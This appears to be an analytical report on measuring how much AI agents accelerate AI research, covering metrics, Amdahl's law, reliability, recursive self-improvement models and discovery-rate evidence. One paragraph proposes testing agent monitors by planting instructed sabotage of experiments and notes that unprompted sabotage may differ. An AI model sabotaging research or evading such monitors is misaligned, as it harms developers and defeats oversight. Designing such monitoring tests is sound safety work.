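| Researchers' time | Software sorts what people do on their screens into activities such as coding, analysis and reviewing AI output | It misses thinking away from the screen and raises privacy concerns |
| Capital's share | Spending on computing as a share of all AI research spending | Prices can change it without any automation |
| Use of computing power | The share that goes to each research activity, including running AI models inside the company | Companies need a system for classifying it |
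| Number of researchers | Headcount by team and seniority | Companies may hire more people while human work is still a bottleneck |
| Defects in AI work | Faults in a random sample, sorted by how closely people reviewed each item | People disagree about what counts as a fault in research |
| AI in major decisions | A short survey whenever staff approve something such as a large training run | Staff may understate AI's role |

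Researchers' time may be the most useful of these for estimating how much faster research has become. Suppose a project takes 20 hours of coding and 20 hours of other work. AI cuts the coding to 10 hours, so a 40-hour week is now enough for 1.33 projects. The researcher spends 13.3 hours of that week coding and 26.7 hours on the other work, whose share of the week rises from 50% to 67%. If AI speeds up only some activities and projects need the same mix of work as before, then

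speed-up = share of time on the other work now / share before

In the example, this gives 67% / 50% = 1.33. Output therefore can't double if the work AI doesn't speed up already took more than half of people's time. The formula doesn't hold if researchers use AI for extra work of little value or start choosing different kinds of projects. A company would also need time records from before its researchers adopted agents, or at least from teams that adopted them late.

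Capital's share is easier to calculate because companies already know what they spend. If a company spends $3 billion on computing and $1 billion on everything else, the share is 75%. The share would rise if AI replaced some of the staff, but it would also rise to 78% if computing became 20% more expensive and nothing else changed. Using fixed prices would remove this effect, but the share could still rise if the company bought more computing to train larger models.

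Figures on the use of computing power need enough detail to show where it moves. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, in the reinforcement-learning work OpenAI analysed, the computing assigned to models of that class fell by 59.2%, while that assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the total and that the total fell by only about 2%, so someone who saw only the total would have missed a large disruption.

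Interruptions like this could also help companies measure what agents contribute. If some teams lost access to the best model and others kept it, OpenAI could compare how each group's work changed. The comparison would be fair only if the restrictions didn't also stop the first group's experiments, as they partly did here.

Anthropic estimates that in one week in July, safety work used about 6% of its computing for AI research and about 12% of its computing for research driven by AI. It calls these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research relies more on people than on computing.

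Chan and colleagues also suggest measuring the pace of progress directly, by the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. This measure can mislead when companies train larger models, because some methods help more at larger scales. In a comparison they cite, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at one scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much computing power. Efficiency can therefore rise without any new ideas, so companies should measure it at several fixed scales.

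Companies could test their monitoring of agents by telling an agent to sabotage an experiment in a copy of their research environment and recording how often the monitors detect it. If the monitors detected nearly all the planted sabotage, Anthropic's figure of one blocked decision in 47,000 would be better evidence that real sabotage is rare. Even then, the evidence wouldn't be conclusive, because an agent that follows instructions to misbehave may act differently from one that misbehaves unprompted.

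### What outside evaluators could verify

Companies have reasons to publish numbers that make their products look good. OpenAI has already repeated the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in a post about the value of AI for businesses. Even if every published number is correct, outsiders can't tell whether the unpublished ones are less favorable. Publishing a fixed list of metrics on fixed dates would make it harder for companies to select only the favorable ones.

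Anthropic plans to place independent evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They would check safety practices, report incidents and monitor metrics such as the automation index. They could also rate a random sample of the work records, talk to the people who did the work, and measure how often their own ratings matched the AI rater's. With a sample of 400 records, an estimate of 26% would have a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The evaluators could also look for agent use and human work that the records leave out.

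Evaluators would have more trouble verifying a claim about the pace of progress, because nobody can observe what the company would have achieved without AI. They could compare teams that adopted agents at different times, or see whether particular improvements depended on experiments that agents had proposed. Both methods require detailed knowledge of the company's research, which the company has the most reason to keep secret.

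METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much secrecy can limit what the public learns. It relies on extensive access to non-public information, which Anthropic had the right to redact before publication. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to put it together.

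Readers therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. But the arrangement did allow METR to publish a conclusion that was less reassuring and perhaps unwelcome to the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

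Companies and governments could publish some of the evidence in a less sensitive form. A company could set its research efficiency in a chosen month to 100 and publish only the changes since then, and evaluators could confirm the calculation without revealing the methods behind it. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for figures such as capital's share of spending and the use of computing power, and possibly publish only industry totals. Totals would protect individual companies but could hide a rapid acceleration at one of them, so officials receiving the reports would still need to see each company's figures.

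## Which missing abilities would change real output

An agent can become much better at one part of a job while the whole job gets only slightly faster, because the other parts take as long as before. To judge which missing abilities matter most, we need to know how much of the work depends on each one and what people would do with the time they saved.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the overall effect of making one part of a process faster. If that part takes a share p of the time and becomes s times faster, then

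overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding takes 40% of a researcher's time and becomes ten times faster, the whole job becomes about 1.56 times faster (1 / (0.6 + 0.04)). Even if coding took no time, the job would be only about 1.67 times faster (1 / 0.6).

After the tenfold gain, coding takes up only about 6% of the researcher's time. Doubling its speed again would raise the overall speed-up from 1.56 to 1.61, while making everything else 10% faster would raise it to 1.71. Scores on coding benchmarks can therefore keep rising even as each further gain adds less to the researcher's overall speed.

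METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) gives a real example from Google DeepMind, whose AlphaEvolve system sped up an important calculation in the company's Gemini models by 23%. This cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. By Amdahl's law, the calculation must have taken about 5% of the training time.

### When people shift their effort

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same mix of work. But if coding becomes cheap, researchers may choose projects that need more of it, for example by building five variants of a method instead of arguing about which one to build. Economists measure how easily one kind of work can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, uses it in this formula:

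speed-up = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

β is the share of time that went to coding before AI, and g is how many times faster coding has become. When σ = 0, the formula is Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, it approaches g^β. The table uses the same example, with β = 0.4 and g = 10.

| σ | Overall speed-up | Share of time spent coding afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed mix of work) | 1.56 | 6% |
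| 0.5 | 1.89 | 17% |
| 1 | 2.51 | 40% |
| 2 | 4.60 | 87% |

The same coding agent could thus make a researcher 1.6 or 4.6 times as productive. Records of how researchers spend their time would help show which figure is more accurate, provided the researchers divide their time sensibly.

Kwa applied this reasoning to the eightfold rise in merged code per person at Anthropic. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and every project needed a fixed mix of work, code output could at most double, however fast coding became. An eightfold rise would rule out such a strict bottleneck. Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though he notes that others at METR disagree.

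His estimate holds only if the new code is roughly as useful as the old. His rough central figure from METR's first trial is that AI needs 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing. If that is right, the productivity gain falls to a factor of about 2. It could be smaller still if much of the extra code has little value, as the slower growth of releases on GitHub suggests.

### When computing power is the limit

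AI researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

speed-up of research = (speed-up of researchers)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

If computing power stays the same, the 1.56-fold gain in researchers' productivity in the first example speeds up research by a factor of 1.28. Doubling the pace of research would require researchers to be about 3.5 times as productive. If experiments already fill the computing cluster and nobody can choose them better or make them use less computing power, faster coding only adds to the experiments waiting to run. Tripling the computing power would speed up research by a factor of 1.6 without any help from AI, so faster progress alone doesn't show that AI is doing more of the research.

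Anthropic's own figures suggest that the limits may be tighter than this formula implies. Staff reported a median productivity gain of 100% from Claude Opus 4.6, according to *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Under Greenblatt's formula, that gain would make research 46% faster. But in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that coding models gave a total speed-up of only 15–20%. Either staff overestimated their gains or something else was holding research back.

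### Reliability and repair

If a task has 50 steps that each succeed 99% of the time, and any failure spoils the result, the agent completes the task about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). With 500 steps, that falls to about 0.7%.

The result is very different if the agent notices and repairs its errors. If it repairs a share c of them, then

success rate = (1 − 0.01 × (1 − c))⁵⁰

An agent that repairs half its errors completes the task 78% of the time, and one that repairs nine out of ten completes it 95% of the time. Repairing nine errors in ten has the same effect as making a tenth as many, so the agent can attempt tasks ten times as long with the same success rate. Real errors aren't independent, though, and an agent that misunderstands the goal at the start may need to redo everything that follows.

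Reliability also affects how much time people save by delegating. If a task takes a person eight hours, checking the agent's work takes two, and the person redoes every failure, delegation takes an average of 5.2 hours of the person's time at a 61% success rate and 2.4 hours at 95%. If the agent with the 95% success rate could also reliably flag its wrong results, checking might take only half an hour, and the average would fall to 0.9 hours.

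### Which gaps matter most

The value of a missing ability depends on how much time or computing power people now spend making up for it. If they spend a share w of their time doing so, gaining the ability would multiply their output by at most 1 / (1 − w), assuming a fixed mix of work. In METR's first trial, developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, so perfect AI output would have made them about 10% more productive through this saving alone. Similar figures for AI researchers using today's agents don't seem to be public, so the order below is a judgement. It applies to AI research in a company whose experiments already use most of its computing power.

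Research judgement probably comes first, because it is the only one of the six abilities that directly makes each experiment more valuable. If one experiment in ten leads to an improvement and better choices raise that to two in ten, a company gets twice as many improvements from the same computing power. To test agents' judgement, the company could collect proposals from agents and researchers, run a random sample of both, and compare the improvements per unit of computing power. The people running the experiments shouldn't know who proposed them. Agents would have closed the gap if their proposals did as well as those of the company's better researchers, including on improvements that have to work at full scale.

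The ability to check one's own work ranks second, and would rank first for ordinary software development. It raises the success rate on almost every task and reduces the time people spend on review, which is scarce at companies where agents write most of the code. Evaluators could ask an agent to estimate the chance that its work is acceptable before maintainers or researchers grade it. About 95% of the work given a 95% estimate should pass, and the agent should give estimates that high often enough to be useful. A company could then randomly assign some of this high-scoring work to a lighter review and check whether more faults appear in it over the following months than in the rest.

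The ability to abandon a failing approach comes third. Suppose an agent has six days, and each approach it tries has a 30% chance of working. If it spends all six days on one approach, it succeeds 30% of the time. If it can recognise a failure after a day, it can try six approaches and succeed 88% of the time (1 − 0.7⁶). But if the one-day test wrongly rejects half of the good approaches, the success rate falls to 62%. The agents in the shadow evaluations made both errors, dropping ambitious ideas after weak tests and then staying with poor ones. To measure this ability, researchers could give agents projects with several possible approaches, including some that experts know to be dead ends, and record how long agents spend on the bad ones and how often they drop the good ones. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, Anthropic says that its Opus 5 model wastes less effort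 on dead ends and checks its work more reliably, but this is a claim about its own product.

Reliability over long tasks ranks fourth only because better checking would already provide much of it. The remaining benefit is fewer handovers. If a person spends half an hour inspecting an agent's work after every four hours, a 40-hour project takes five hours of inspection. If the agent can safely work for 20 hours at a time, inspection takes one hour. The evidence that agents had closed this gap would be a horizon residual near zero, success on nearly every repeated attempt, and little human time per finished project.

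Knowledge of a large codebase ranks fifth, although it may rank first for teams that maintain old systems. At the software company that set out to double its output, adopting AI raised the number of pull requests by 44% in newer repositories and 12% in older ones. If agents' lack of knowledge explains the whole difference, fixing it would raise the number of pull requests in the older repositories by a further 29% (1.44 / 1.12). To test this ability directly, evaluators could give agents the same changes to make in a private codebase, with and without notes written by its maintainers. Once the notes no longer improved the results, agents would be learning what they needed from the code itself.

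Working with other people comes last for now, because a person can often supply missing information in a few minutes if the agent asks. It will matter more as projects get longer, since a misunderstood requirement can spoil weeks of work. In tests where a colleague knows something the agent needs, evaluators could measure both the work the agent has to redo and the time the colleague spends answering, since an agent that asks about everything would avoid mistakes but take up too much of its colleagues' time.

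The ranking of missing abilities by their effect on output would change as agents improved. Suppose two kinds of work each take 40% of a researcher's time, and everything else takes 20%. Fully automating either one alone makes the researcher 1.67 times as productive, but automating both makes them five times as productive. An ability that would have little effect today may therefore matter a great deal once agents have gained another.

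### A model of AI that speeds up its own development

AI research also differs from most work because its output can speed up later research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Altho​ff and colleagues (2026) ask when this feedback would be strong enough to create what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps accelerating without more people or computing power.

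The basic model starts with algorithmic efficiency, A. If researchers find a way to train an equally capable model with half the computing power, A doubles. Two feedback loops affect how quickly A improves. In the first, past discoveries change how hard the next ones are to find, and in most fields the next ones become harder. In the second, called the core loop, greater efficiency produces more capable AI models, which help find further improvements.

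They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

e₁ + e₂ × e₃ > 1

where e₁ is the direct effect of A on the number of new improvements, e₂ is the effect of AI capability on new improvements, and e₃ is the effect of A on capability. The threshold is 1 because if A doubles and yearly improvements more than double, the percentage growth rate rises.

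Cunningham and colleagues combine people, AI agents and experiments into one measure of research effort so that they can use available data. The condition then becomes that the product of three quantities must exceed 1.

| Quantity | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research: growth in efficiency divided by growth in research effort | 1 | Both roughly tripled each year |
| Effect of capability on research effort | About 0.09, probably too high | A survey of Anthropic staff |
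| Effect of efficiency on capability | 6.5 | Comparison of models trained with different amounts of computing power |

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. A value of 6.5 means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. Given the first and third estimates, the loop sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%.

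The estimate of the actual effect compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. It assumes that AI gave no clear benefit at the start and uses the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview as the end point. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09). The product of the three quantities is about 0.56, a little over half of what a self-sustaining acceleration needs.

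Feedback of this strength would still matter. An increase in research effort that would raise efficiency by 10% without feedback would eventually raise it by about 24% with it. But the staff probably overestimated their gains. Cunningham and colleagues also note that a gain in people's productivity raises total research effort by less, because people are only one input.

Other assumptions would make the loop stronger. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, as in one estimate cited in the paper, instead of threefold, and research effort still tripled each year, the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the 9% estimate. The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If the gain doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent figure would be 19% per point. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in a METR note also titled *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*,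 call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. The estimate is better evidence of which quantities to measure than of whether the loop is above the threshold.

Even a loop above the threshold might not stay there. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power for training, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Total efficiency rises only 1.8-fold, and it cannot more than double unless the other process also improves. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising code, from broad ones that affect the whole economy. The core loop needs only narrow capabilities, so AI research could speed up a lot while other work changed much less.

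AI progress can keep accelerating itself without full automation, but even full automation isn't enough if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows too quickly. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a "reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of research. When this number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can be fast even if the number never reaches 1.

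### Which evaluations would supply the missing numbers

The most uncertain quantity is the effect of capability on research effort, which benchmarks don't measure. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial that compares people working with models of different capability. The trial would be more informative if the models were several ECI points apart. With models one point apart, researchers would have to tell a 15% gain from a 9% gain. With models five points apart, the gains would be about 100% and 54%, which researchers might be able to tell apart even in a fairly small trial.

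The trial would need to measure finished research, because faster coding might not speed up the research if a later step holds it up. One group of researchers could use the older model and another the newer one, with tasks and graders taken from shadow evaluations. METR's curves of score against spending could show what agents add when they work alone.

Measuring the return to research would require companies to publish how fast their spending on staff, experiments and AI agents grows, adjusted for prices. OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, but Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what companies spend on such agents. The calculation also needs the growth in algorithmic efficiency, which is among the metrics Chan and colleagues propose.

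A company could also test whether computing power or labour limits its research by randomly giving some teams more of each. As a much cheaper first step, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers added almost nothing but doubling both nearly doubled progress, computing power would be the bottleneck. The answers would be guesses, but they could show where an experiment is worth the cost.

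### Have discoveries sped up?

If AI had greatly accelerated research, we might expect more discoveries. In August 2026, METR used AI agents to collect and analyse public records from cyber security, mathematics and algorithms, looking for a change in pace around January. METR warns that mistakes probably remain in the data and analysis.

The clearest acceleration was in finding security flaws.

| Software | Flaws reported in 2025 | Flaws reported in 2026 | Share of 2026 flaws marked as found with AI |
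|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, a data transfer tool | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 42% |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 46% confirmed |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 1.3% |

The extra reports aren't all trivial. In cURL, the number of flaws above the lowest severity rose from 2 to 14. But in general the number of severe flaws grew more slowly than the total, and the number that attackers are known to have exploited grew more slowly still. The security company VulnCheck counted 45% more reported flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more exploited ones. Attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after it is reported, so this gap may narrow.

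In mathematics, the number of new combinatorics papers posted on the main preprint server nearly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July. But paper counts are a poor measure of discoveries. In June, *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) looked at a large set of papers on the same server and found no sign that each paper contained more results.

Lists of open problems are a better measure, but they are short. Mathematicians resolved 13 problems from Ben Green's list of 100 between 2019 and 2025. By mid-August 2026 they had resolved three more, at least in part, two of them with AI. At the 2019–2025 rate, there would be about an 11% chance of three or more in a period of that length. METR therefore calls the evidence from such lists weak. The much longer list of problems by Paul Erdős shows a clearer increase, but the dates of its solutions are unreliable.

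METR found no clear acceleration in seven data series on algorithmic progress. AI has made five recorded contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, but they account for a fairly small share of the total improvement. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year from better software since 2013, and that rate hasn't changed recently. An AI system set the accepted record for training a small image classifier, but its 23% improvement isn't unusually large compared with past improvements.

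METR suggests several reasons why these fields differ. People may have spent far more on searching for security flaws, or current AI may be better suited to that work. AI companies may also be keeping their best algorithms secret, so the public record of algorithms could miss the discoveries that matter most for AI progress. That record is reasonable evidence against a large public acceleration by August, but weak evidence about what was happening inside the companies.

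These series are useful because they measure results, whoever produced them. They can reveal a large change, but they can't show its cause without information on how much people and companies spent. Small or rare changes are hard to see. Gurobi, a mathematical optimisation program in METR's sample, has only one major release a year, so even a doubling of its rate of improvement could take several years to confirm.

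### The dispute over what limits AI progress

Some people think most AI progress comes from engineering and improvements on fixed metrics, as in Anthropic's argument about scaling systems up and fixing what breaks. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, similarly thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI has recently done well, where great persistence can uncover many easy improvements.

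The strongest evidence for this view may be METR's October assessment of Anthropic. According to Noahpinion, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. That guess relies on Anthropic's internal measure of capability. New methods can also speed up progress without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

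Others expect judgement or computing power to limit progress. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a model in which agents collect the easy improvements and then face diminishing returns, so it is best to use agents first and people afterwards. Experiments also use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. This weakens Patel's comparison with mathematics, because a program can often check a proof with little computing power, while a new training method may need a test at full scale. But good judgement is more valuable when experiments need so much computing power, so agents that learned to choose experiments well could greatly reduce the amount needed.

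Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' central figures imply a factor of only about 1.8. Their model gives a factor of about 6.5, within Naam's range, if the true gain in researchers' productivity was twofold instead of fourfold and only 55% of it, on a logarithmic scale, carried over to research effort. The loop would then have a strength of 0.15. Both changes are plausible, so the two estimates disagree less than they appear to.

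Naam also argues, in Noahpinion's summary, that OpenAI's figures show AI can automate only short pieces of research, and that each further gain in capability should speed up research by less. He adds that faster progress would need exponentially more money and computing power, and that he saw no sign of an acceleration when he wrote in September.

Automating many short tasks can save a lot of time even if people still connect them, so the point about short tasks is less decisive than it seems. Diminishing returns are a better reason for doubt, though research effort has so far grown fast enough to keep efficiency rising steadily. METR's October findings are evidence that progress has accelerated, at least at Anthropic. Woodhouse writes in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic has since acknowledged that its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025.

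Even a doubling wouldn't show that Naam is wrong about the strength of the loop, because AI can cause most of an acceleration while progress still depends on adding people and computing power each year. Naam expects very rapid progress and says he could be wrong about the rest. The practical difference between the estimates depends on how quickly the loop is getting stronger. If its strength doubled every year, a loop at 0.56 would reach the threshold in about ten months, and one at 0.15 in a little under three years.
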